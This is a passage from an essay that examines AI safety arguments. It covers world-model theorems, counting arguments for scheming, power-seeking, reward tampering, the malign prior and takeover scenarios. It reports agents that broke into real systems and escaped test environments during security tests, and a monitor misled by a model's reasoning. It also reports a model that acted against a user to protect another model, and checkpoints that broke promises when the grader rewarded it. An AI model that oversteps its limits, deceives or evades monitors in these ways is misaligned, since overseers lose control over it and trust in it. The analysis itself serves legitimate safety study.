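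The extension to environments that the agent sees only partly is less impressive than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the test goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door as often as necessary, so only the opening bet requires knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. When everything looks the same, an agent can be perfect at such goals and know nothing about the underlying states.

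*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces hidden states with predictions about what the agent will observe after certain actions. An agent that does well on bets about these observations must remember enough of its past to distinguish situations that call for different bets. This setting is closer to that of a real agent, which never sees the true state of the world, but it does not yield a full model of that state.

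Nayebi also requires the agent to do well only on average, not on every goal. Suppose one side of a bet has a 75% chance of winning and the other 25%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on this bet must choose the better side at least 85% of the time, so its choices still carry information. But under this weaker requirement, part of the possible error no longer shrinks as the goals get deeper. With an average failure rate of 0.1, Nayebi's bound on the average error in a fully visible environment never falls below 0.1.

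Nayebi observes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must represent distinctions that never matter to its goals. The breadth of the guaranteed world model therefore depends on the breadth of the goals. An agent that can handle every long task in a warehouse must know the warehouse, but it may know nothing about banks.

### What do exchangeable goals cost?

The agents in these theorems accept whatever goal someone gives them. Many discussions of AI risk assume a similar separation between knowledge and goals. In the textbook design, a world model predicts the results of actions, a reward function scores the results, and a planner searches for the actions with the best score. Replacing the reward function produces an agent that is equally good at pursuing a different goal.

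This flexibility takes a lot of computation, because planning can be very hard and a pure planner has to plan again for every decision. Many systems that learn from rewards avoid repeating this work by turning its results into habits, which link each situation directly to an action. A commuter who turns left at the church every morning saves effort in the same way, but may also turn left on a day when they need to go to the airport. In such a system, the goal has shaped all the habits and is no longer a separate component.

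A system with one goal can learn even less, because it can skip facts that are irrelevant to that goal. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simple policy for a single goal assigns one action to each state. There are 5^20 such policies, so knowing which one is best reveals at most about 46 bits about the environment. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, each with its own list of probabilities for the next state. A system with one goal can ignore most of these probabilities, but the agents that Richens and colleagues describe can't.

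Whether habits or planning takes less computation depends on how often the goal changes. Suppose planning takes 1,000 units of computation per decision, while a habit takes a million units to learn and 1 unit to use. The habit takes less computation overall after about 1,000 decisions with the same goal. A system that gets a new goal every hour may never reach that point, unless its goals are similar enough to share habits. Efficient systems are therefore likely to use habits for what comes up often and planning for the rest.

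The difficulty of switching goals doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, a standard claim in the literature on AI risk that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The thesis is about which agents could exist, not whether one agent could easily switch goals. Two equally intelligent agents could have different goals, habits, and knowledge.

The difficulty of making a system flexible undermines the picture of a perfect planner whose goal is a single replaceable part. A real system would probably pursue familiar goals better than new ones, and might apply habits from training where they don't belong. But this does not clearly make it safer. If a bad goal is spread across thousands of habits, engineers can't find it in one place or correct it by replacing one component. Customers also want systems that constantly accept new instructions, so developers have a reason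 to build in flexibility despite the difficulty. How much harder flexibility is to achieve across the breadth of human work is an empirical question.

### Can a system be broad without being an agent?

If a system can have broad knowledge without having goals, people could try to build one that does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses these theories to answer questions. Its answers would be probabilities, and its developers would train it to explain human behaviour rather than to imitate people or try to please them.

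Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could speed up research in fields such as medicine, help people build more intelligent systems safely, and act as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability was too high.

Even a system that only makes predictions could influence the world. If it forecasts that a candidate will lose an election, the candidate's supporters may stay at home and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded in training for real-world accuracy could learn to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. They would also ask the system about a hypothetical world in which it does not exist or has no influence. They want an objective with a single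 best solution, so that more computing power brings the system closer to the correct probabilities and leaves less room for a hidden agenda. These safeguards are part of a research plan, and no working system has them yet.

The theorems about world models are compatible with the plan, because they show that a broad agent must contain a world model but leave open whether a world model can exist without an agent. Richens and colleagues also note that an accurate world model is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined objective, without further experience. Someone could ask Scientist AI how likely each of a thousand actions is to make money, carry out the best one, and repeat. The whole loop would then be a goal-directed agent, even though Scientist AI would only be answering questions.

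Turning a predictor into an agent may not even require a loop. Zhu describes a policy and a world model as two kinds of prediction learned from the same data. A policy predicts the next action in a given situation, while a world model predicts what follows from an action. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scientist can model agents without being an agent. This is true, but an accurate prediction of what a skilled criminal would do next is useful to anyone who wants to do the same. The proposal's safety therefore depends partly on who can ask questions and what they do with the answers. Bengio and colleagues recognise that some people may build dangerous agents deliberately, but a guardrail restrains only the agents that someone has connected to it.

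Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions can guide the design of experiments, so that discovery doesn't require agents trained by reinforcement learning. But a system that picks the experiment it expects to be most informative is goal-directed in a limited sense, because it chooses an action for its predicted outcome. People could approve each experiment, but this would lose some of the speed that makes automated research attractive.

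Guardrails would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose one allows any action with at most a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and the agents it supervises take a million actions a day. Even if all its estimates are correct, it could allow an average of one serious harm per day. The limit would have to be much stricter, and such small probabilities are hard to check for actions nobody has tried before.

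These objections show that the step from a broad predictor to an agent could be short, so a world with excellent predictors might soon contain agents too. They don't rule out a system that is broadly competent without being an agent.

### Agents that did not stop

Leading companies are already building general agents, and their reports from 2026 include cases in which agents pursued a task too far. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the computers of three organisations during security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In all four Anthropic incidents, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them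 to real systems.

Anthropic at first thought that the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise, but its longer assessment in September found that they tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. For the most serious case, researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and added stronger hints that the setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but didn't behave very differently, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model took unauthorised actions although the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

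The incidents are strong evidence that general models can pursue an assigned goal for many hours and find ways around obstacles. They also show that the models don't reliably give up a goal when they should. But the incidents are not evidence that the models have independent goals. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. In some cases the models tried to stop. One did stop when it identified its target as real, though it usually continued when researchers reran the episode.

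Unlike in ordinary use, the models in these tests had instructions to break into a target, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for an attack. But an agent without goals of its own can still cause harm by pursuing someone else's goal beyond the limits that person had in mind.

Anthropic then repeated the most serious scenario in a simulation. The original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models are general systems too, so breadth alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic suspects that changes in training caused it. We can't infer from these theorems about competence which goals and habits training produces.

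Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most serious incident because it relied on the model's statement that nothing real was at stake. A guardrail of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose would have to determine independently whether anything real was at stake.

There is some evidence that models can act beyond their assigned task. Anthropic describes cases on its Alignment Science Blog in which a model acted on a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. These are selected case studies, so they show that such behaviour can occur, but not how common it is or whether it becomes more common as models become more broadly competent.

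## Do formal results tell us which goals a trained system will have?

Many goals can fit the same training, just as many functions can fit the same labelled examples. If two goals lead to the same action in every training case, more training of the same kind can't favour one over the other, so which one the system learns depends on its inductive bias. The no-free-lunch argument therefore applies to goals as well as predictions, and so does the main objection to it, that real learners don't give every possibility equal weight.

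### Two goals that fit the same training

A video game might give a point for touching a coin and place the coin at the right-hand end of all 1,000 training levels. An agent that wants the coin scores 1,000, and so does an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end. If a new level has the coin on the left, the first agent goes left and the second goes right. Someone who thought before training that the second goal was twice as likely as the first should still think so after a million such training levels, because both goals predict every move equally well.

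Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2022, and their agent learned to run to the right. It was still good at the game in the new levels, but it used its skill for something its designers didn't want. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as a famous case of the right behaviour for the wrong reason. It also mentions a 2018 pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease.

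These experiments show that the problem occurs, but not how often. "Goal" is also a loose word for what such a small agent learned, which may have been only a habit of moving right.

### Can an observer infer preferences from behaviour?

Watching an agent in more situations would distinguish the two goals in the coin game. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that remains even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann had humans in mind, because one proposal for making AI safe is to have it infer what people want from their behavior.

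"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits an agent into a reward function R, which says how much the agent values each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

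A woman who orders tea every morning illustrates the problem. At least three simple explanations fit her behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for tea, 0 for anything else | She wants tea and gets it |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for tea, 0 for anything else | She hates tea and always chooses what she likes least |
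| Always orders tea | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |

Preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy for no-free-lunch problems, doesn't work here. Any planner and reward function that fit a policy must together contain at least about as much information as the policy, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy. The explanations in the table need only a few bits more than this minimum, however complicated the policy is. A realistic explanation, in which the woman likes tea but sometimes forgets her purse, also has to say which of her actions are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. Any realistic explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length, which reverses the sign of the reward function and has the planner reverse it back.

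These claims depend on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has satisfactorily defined, so Armstrong and Mindermann call their results about simplicity semi-formal. Leike and Hutter found the same problem with universal agents.

Guessing wrong can lead to a large loss of reward. Rewards in this framework range from −1 to 1, so an assistant that serves coffee to someone who values tea at 1 and coffee at −1 falls short of the best outcome by 2. Choosing by coin toss reduces the expected shortfall only to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does, its shortfall will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function.

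They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people value or how they make mistakes, and that these can't be inferred from behaviour alone. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. An AI could learn them from human judgements, but only if its designers first assumed that those judgements were reliable.

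The result matters less for predicting what an AI will do. All three explanations of the tea drinker predict the same order every morning, so someone who knew an AI's entire policy could judge its safety without settling what it "really" wants. But nobody knows the entire policy of a large model, and its behaviour in tests may not carry over to new situations, as in the coin game.

### The counting argument for deceptive goals

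The most worrying goals are those that would lead a system to behave well in training deliberately. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith uses "schemer" for a model that pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power and pursue its own aims later. His strict counting argument is that a model without hidden motives needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because any such goal gives it a reason to perform well for now. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

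Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument more convincing. Its claim is only that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. In *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), the general pattern is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Most of the dispute is about whether training provides such a reason.

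Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises its training data can do anything on new inputs. On this reasoning, there are more memorising networks, so training should produce one.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The network trained on 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions get all of them right. Networks trained on such problems still generalise, even though only one of these functions is addition and the share that get even half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate.

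Ordinary training can find networks that do well on new data even though bad networks exist and aren't hard to reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to do badly on new images, and found settings that were nearly perfect on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. Many of these settings were close to those that ordinary training finds, which classified 98.5% of new images correctly.

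Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one. The principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes. If we gave equal weight to every angle at which a die could come to rest, rather than to its six faces, we would expect it to land often on a corner. They conclude that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1%.

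They also doubt that a system's goal is a separate thing that training could choose at random. In their view, behaviour comes first, and a goal is a description of patterns in it. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who calls the high resource demands of keeping a system's goal replaceable "a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem". Those demands are real, but the theorem doesn't establish them, because it gives no information about how much computation or memory a flexible system needs on real tasks.

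### Does the parody refute the argument?

The parody defeats the strict version because any reason that version gives for counting goals equally would also apply to functions. Several replies are attempts to repair the argument by counting something else.

One reply is to count settings of the network instead of functions. If a machine's behaviour depends on 20 bits, a function that needs only 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2^15 = 32,768 settings produce it. Only 2^5 = 32 settings produce a function that needs 15 bits. Counting every setting equally therefore favours simple functions and predicts generalisation, roughly as Mingard and colleagues found in small networks with random weights. On this view, counting settings and preferring simple functions amount to the same thing.

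A commenter on the essay argues that a simplicity preference could still favour schemers as a group, because "pick any goal" is a shorter specification than "be helpful". If the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify and the machinery for scheming takes 10, schemers with all possible goals together get about a million times the weight of the intended model. If the machinery takes 50 bits, the ratio is reversed. Nobody knows the real numbers. The commenter argues that the machinery would add little, since a very capable AI must be able to plan and deceive anyway. But a model can have these abilities without using them all the time, and the commenter accepts that deception takes extra computation because the model must keep track of both the truth and its story.

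Another commenter objects that once goals have different weights, counting them doesn't tell us which one a system is likely to learn. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter also points out that the original coin-game problem was easy to fix, because putting the coin in a random place in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the agent seek it. If the coin is on the left in 20 of 1,000 levels, an agent that always runs right loses only 2% of its reward. Many strange goals still fit all 1,000 levels, but the agent learned the intended one.

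This is encouraging, but the designers had to know which two goals to separate. It also wouldn't work on a schemer that recognised the new levels as training and collected the coin.

Overfitting was also a serious problem before researchers developed methods to avoid it. The success of today's networks shows that this kind of problem can be solved, but not that anyone has solved it for goals. Belrose and Pope have refuted the claim that scheming is likely merely because schemers are numerous. But their estimate of a 0.1% chance of scheming needs positive evidence about the biases of training, and they offer only brief arguments for it, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually.

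### Why would most goals favour power?

A better-known formal result, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* by Turner and colleagues (2019), concerns how agents act on their goals. They study agents that act optimally for a given reward function, and define a state's power roughly as how well an optimal agent could do from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

In a simple case, an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or keep running and choose among three others. Its reward depends only on the final state. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best reward available averages ½ if the agent is switched off and ¾ if it keeps running, so staying on gives it more power. There are 4! = 24 ways to rank the four final states. The switched-off state comes first in 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18.

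The theorem generalises this count to all the versions of any reward function that can be made by shuffling its values among the states. If one action leaves open everything that another does, up to a relabelling of the states, and more, then under certain conditions it is optimal for at least as many of these versions as the other action is. This doesn't follow from the definition of power alone, because an action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a power of ¾ and another to ⅔, but the second is more likely to be optimal.

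The shuffled versions of a reward function form a set closed under permutation, the condition under which all search algorithms perform equally. A search algorithm has no information about where the high values are, so no search order helps on average. The result for Turner's agent is different because the agent has this information, so it benefits from having more places within reach.

The objection to closed sets in search applies here too. A reward function for tidying a kitchen gives similar values to similar kitchens, while most of its shuffled versions reward arbitrary arrangements of plates. Developers also choose rewards deliberately. If they succeed in giving an agent one of the 6 rankings that put being switched off first, the other 18 don't affect what it does. The theorem therefore doesn't give the probability that a trained system seeks power.

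The theorem is also about optimal agents, which training doesn't produce. Højmark and colleagues cite a later point by Turner that a model can reliably take actions that earn high reward without having a concept of reward.

An argument for power-seeking doesn't have to rely on an average over possible goals. The goal of Byrnes's solar-cell system, for example, gave it a reason to steal money for computing power. We can check whether a given goal provides such a reason, and many goals that people might actually give an AI do. But we still need to know whether the system plans well enough to see that theft would help, and whether it also has goals that count against theft.

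### Do both sides apply the same standard?

Many people who worry about AI reject the no-free-lunch argument against AGI because real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. They therefore need to justify any similar average over goals. The strict counting argument doesn't include such a justification. The power-seeking theorem is somewhat better because it covers each reward function separately, but "most" still means most of the shuffled versions of that function, counted equally. The argument from weighted goals can in principle justify its average, but it needs an estimate of the weights.

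Sceptics also have to be consistent. Someone who takes a uniform average over problems as proof that AGI is impossible can't dismiss counting arguments for using an unrealistic uniform average. Sceptics who reject both averages are consistent, but if they expect training to produce the intended goal, they have to show that the bias of real networks favours it. A general preference for simplicity isn't enough, because "go right" is at least as simple as "find the coin", just as looking for water was simpler than recognising a water bird.

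The evidence that networks generalise is also stronger for skills than for goals. A false belief about how the game works lowers the training score, so training tends to correct it, but a wrong goal doesn't lower the score as long as it leads to the same behaviour in training as the right one. The four-digit addition test problems came from the same source as the training problems, as Goldblum's error bound assumes. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues in which performance in training also predicted performance on fairly different tests. But none of these tests involved a system that had a reason to behave differently when nobody was checking.

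### Measuring what a model is trying to please

In 2026, researchers began to replace these counts with measurements. Much of the work is about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will get a high score and acts on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, but it can't be reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A model that decides against cheating only because the grader might notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

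A reward-seeker and a model that really wants to help behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, about what the grader rewards and what someone else wants, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one example, the first copy learned that the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones, and the second copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, the model is probably trying to please it.

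The contrast between what the grader likes and what users like is necessary because a model that learns only that the grader likes something may infer that users like it too. The researchers used documents instead of instructions because a capable model might recognise an instruction as a test.

They first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified the right target, although the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

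They then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. On average across 14 coding tests, copies of later checkpoints followed the grader more, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

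Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
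|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

A second test, in which models could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The method also detected a difference in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

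This is much better evidence about goals than a count of possible goals, because it shows which of two explanations predicts a model's behaviour. The comparison between checkpoints is more reliable than the absolute figures, since any bias in the documents should affect every checkpoint. But the o3 results come from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. The method can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, so it doesn't detect scheming as such.

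Reinforcement learning hasn't been shown to make every model a reward-seeker. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work properly.

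### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

A theory of training would help explain why o3 changed and whether other models will. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes that a model's final motivations depend on how likely each one was at the start and how well the behaviour it causes gets it selected in training. This resembles Bayesian updating, in which evidence revises an initial probability. In the coin game, selection can't separate the two goals, so only the starting probabilities matter.

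*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and training makes flattering answers 10% more common and the others 10% less common. The covariance is then 0.05, and the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%, even if nobody meant to reward flattery. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, traits that the reward function didn't include still became more common if they correlated positively with reward, and rarer if they correlated negatively.

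Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026), with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework separates and measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, with fixed computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

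An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain this prediction. If 10,000 practice episodes are divided equally among 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets 100 episodes of practice. If a tenth of what a model learns about pleasing graders carries over to every other environment, that skill gets the equivalent of 100 + 0.1 × 9,900 = 1,090 episodes in each one. With only one environment, both would get 10,000. In the toy model, training in more environments can therefore make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments it needs to win, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

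The result assumes that thinking about the grader gives the model an advantage on average and that this skill transfers at least as well as direct skills. If direct skills transfer better, more varied environments could favour them. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker with the same task, which its author considers unrealistic. One commenter points out that arithmetic also works in many environments and isn't reward-seeking, so the prediction favours general strategies of every kind.

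Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of undesirable motivations, including reward-seeking, that would all do about equally well in training. It also says changes to training could help well-intentioned motivations do nearly as well. When several motivations earn the same reward, selection doesn't favor any of them, and the outcome again depends on the model's starting bias and on how each motivation spreads from one environment to another. *Physics of RL* suggests measuring these quantities first in small, purpose-built models, because checking each assumption in a large commercial training run would be hopelessly difficult.

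## Which threat models need a single broadly capable agent?

The goals a system gets from training lead to a takeover only if the system can carry one out. The best-known accounts of how this could happen assume very different abilities. One account, about a predictor that considers every computable hypothesis, depends on something close to universal generality. The others involve systems about as broad as a human or a human organisation, but much more skilled in at least some fields.

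### Agents that seize control of their reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) studies an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. The paper argues that such an agent can never distinguish a message about its goal from the thing the message refers to. If people send it a reward whenever the world is going well, it may conclude that its goal is to receive the reward.

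*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, gives an example. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. Its observations so far fit two hypotheses. Either the reward matches the number on the box, or it matches the number the camera records. To test these, the agent puts a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It gets a reward of 1, so it rejects the first hypothesis and from then on tries only to maximize the number the camera records. More energy can always make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, so the agent ends up competing with people for all the energy on Earth.

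The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong inductive bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
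6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

None of these requires competence at every computable problem. The first requires competence as broad as a human's, and the last two require enough skill to win a contest with humanity. Cohen defends the assumptions in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, where he writes that he expects no existential risk from merely human-level AI unless it helps build something more advanced.

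The third assumption is the most likely to fail for a bounded learner. Suppose the box usually shows 0.8, the agent plans a million steps ahead, and it gives up ten steps of reward, or 8 in total, to run the test with the paper. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can raise its reward from 0.8 to 1 at every later step, a gain of about 200,000. The test is worthwhile unless the agent assigns the hypothesis a probability below 1 in 25,000. If the learner halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, the camera hypothesis would have to be about 15 bits longer than its rival to fall below that threshold.

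For an agent that has only ever seen chess positions, the difference would be far more than 15 bits, because "winning at chess brings reward" is much shorter than a description of the Earth, a computer and the memory cell that records the result. Cohen accepts that such an agent would probably break the third assumption. But he expects advanced agents to work in the real economy and to start from ready-made world models, which would allow a short description of the physical hypothesis. So the argument doesn't apply to a pure specialist, and it gets stronger as a system's knowledge broadens.

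The planning horizon matters just as much. An agent that looked only 20 steps ahead could gain at most 4 from the trick, so it would lose more by running the test than it could gain, even if it were certain of the result. An agent that stops learning after training wouldn't run the test either. Developers can choose either design, but Cohen thinks most won't, because long-term planning and continual learning are very useful.

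Critics also object that a system can earn a lot of reward without aiming for it, as a chess program can by trying to win. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. The agent can do well only by working out what produces reward in each game, and once it has learned this strategy, it would probably consider using it in other settings. This reply is convincing for systems that must learn new tasks from rewards, but less so for a system that receives its tasks in words and gets no reward while it works. The experiments on o3 suggest that training can push a model towards satisfying its grader, but they don't show a model planning to protect its reward signal forever.

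Cohen gives a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails for every dangerously advanced agent that careless developers run, and he considers that figure generous. This and the other probabilities from which he derives a risk of at least 39% are personal judgements.

Most of the argument still holds for a learner of human breadth, since people can easily think of the camera hypothesis and test it. But the takeover doesn't follow. An agent that discovered the trick but couldn't outwit its developers would tape a number over its camera, and they would switch it off.

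### Could its own hypotheses steer a universal predictor?

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a more unusual threat, in which simulated beings manipulate the predictions of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every program that could have produced its data, including short programs that simulate entire universes. Intelligent life might evolve in some of these universes. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's explanation of the argument, inhabitants who find that the laws of their universe are simple will know that their behaviour affects the predictions of anyone who uses Solomonoff induction. They could make their universe output accurate predictions about the user's world for a long time, and then a false one just before an important decision. For example, if the user asks which program to write next, the inhabitants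 could recommend one that serves their own values.

This elaborate explanation can compete with the ordinary explanation of the data because the ordinary one is also long. It has to specify the laws of physics and then pick out one camera in the universe. Inhabitants who want to influence decisions would look only for observers who make important ones, which narrows the search. If picking out the camera takes 200 bits and this shortcut saves 60 of them, the hostile hypothesis's other requirements can take up to 60 bits and it will still be as likely as the ordinary one. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?*, an exchange between Christiano and Cohen, Christiano points out that if a civilisation has only a 1% chance of making such an attempt, this adds 7 bits to the hostile hypothesis.

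In the same exchange, Cohen objects using a no-free-lunch theorem. The inhabitants can't see which features of their universe the outside user reads as output. Cohen imagines a machine with 80 instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, so there are 3^80 (about 10^38) possible ways of reading the universe. If all of them are equally likely, intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants choose what to manipulate. Christiano replies that the inhabitants can ignore the many ways of reading they couldn't influence anyway, and can target many of the others at once, for example by building a quadrillion cameras or controlling the highest-energy events in their universe.

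As in the debate about AI, the disagreement is about whether a uniform average is appropriate. Christiano has the better argument here, because a predictor that favours short programs also favours simple ways of reading a universe. But neither of them calculates how much influence the inhabitants would gain.

Cole Wyeth lists other requirements in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The hostile universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have enough computing power for many simulations, and contain someone who cares a lot about other universes. The user's universe should preferably be simple too. Wyeth came to think the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he guesses that the universal prior isn't dangerous in practice. The hostile universe's inhabitants also have to anticipate which programming language the user's prior uses, because, as Sterkenburg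 argues, there is no truly universal prior.

Limits on computation weaken the argument much more. Because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* objects that the inhabitants of a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate users of a computable approximation, but a practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow. One reply is that the inhabitants could reason about users without simulating them, just as an expert on a government panel can guess how to gain influence without building a copy of the government. That is a fair answer to the point about simulation, but it doesn't address speed, because a learner with any realistic limit on running time would never run the hostile universe's program long enough for life to appear in it.

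A more ordinary version of this threat model still stands, and it needs neither a simulated universe nor a universal prior. A learner that searches through many programs might find one that predicts well and also has a goal. That program could predict accurately until an error would serve its goal. The guarantees for Solomonoff induction limit total error but not when errors happen, so a predictor that may make hundreds of mistakes over an infinite future could make one on the question that matters most. This version is close to Carlsmith's worry about schemers.

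### What do the main takeover scenarios assume?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the classic account of takeover by a single AI. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. But his takeover scenario depends on only six skills: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He argues that a system good enough at improving itself could acquire any of the others it lacked. The book comes closest to universal generality when it describes a perfect Bayesian reasoner, which Bostrom treats as an ideal that real systems can only approximate.

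His scenario also requires one system to get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Slow experiments are a more serious obstacle to this than the no-free-lunch theorems. If an AI that excelled at AI research still needed years of laboratory work to master biology or manufacturing, its rivals would have time to catch up, and there might then be several powerful systems instead of one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares assume even greater ability in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their superintelligence is much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering towards a chosen outcome, except on problems that leave little room to improve on humans. Sable, the AI in the book's central story, starts with much less ability. It escapes from its developer, gets money and relies on people for physical work until it has robots.

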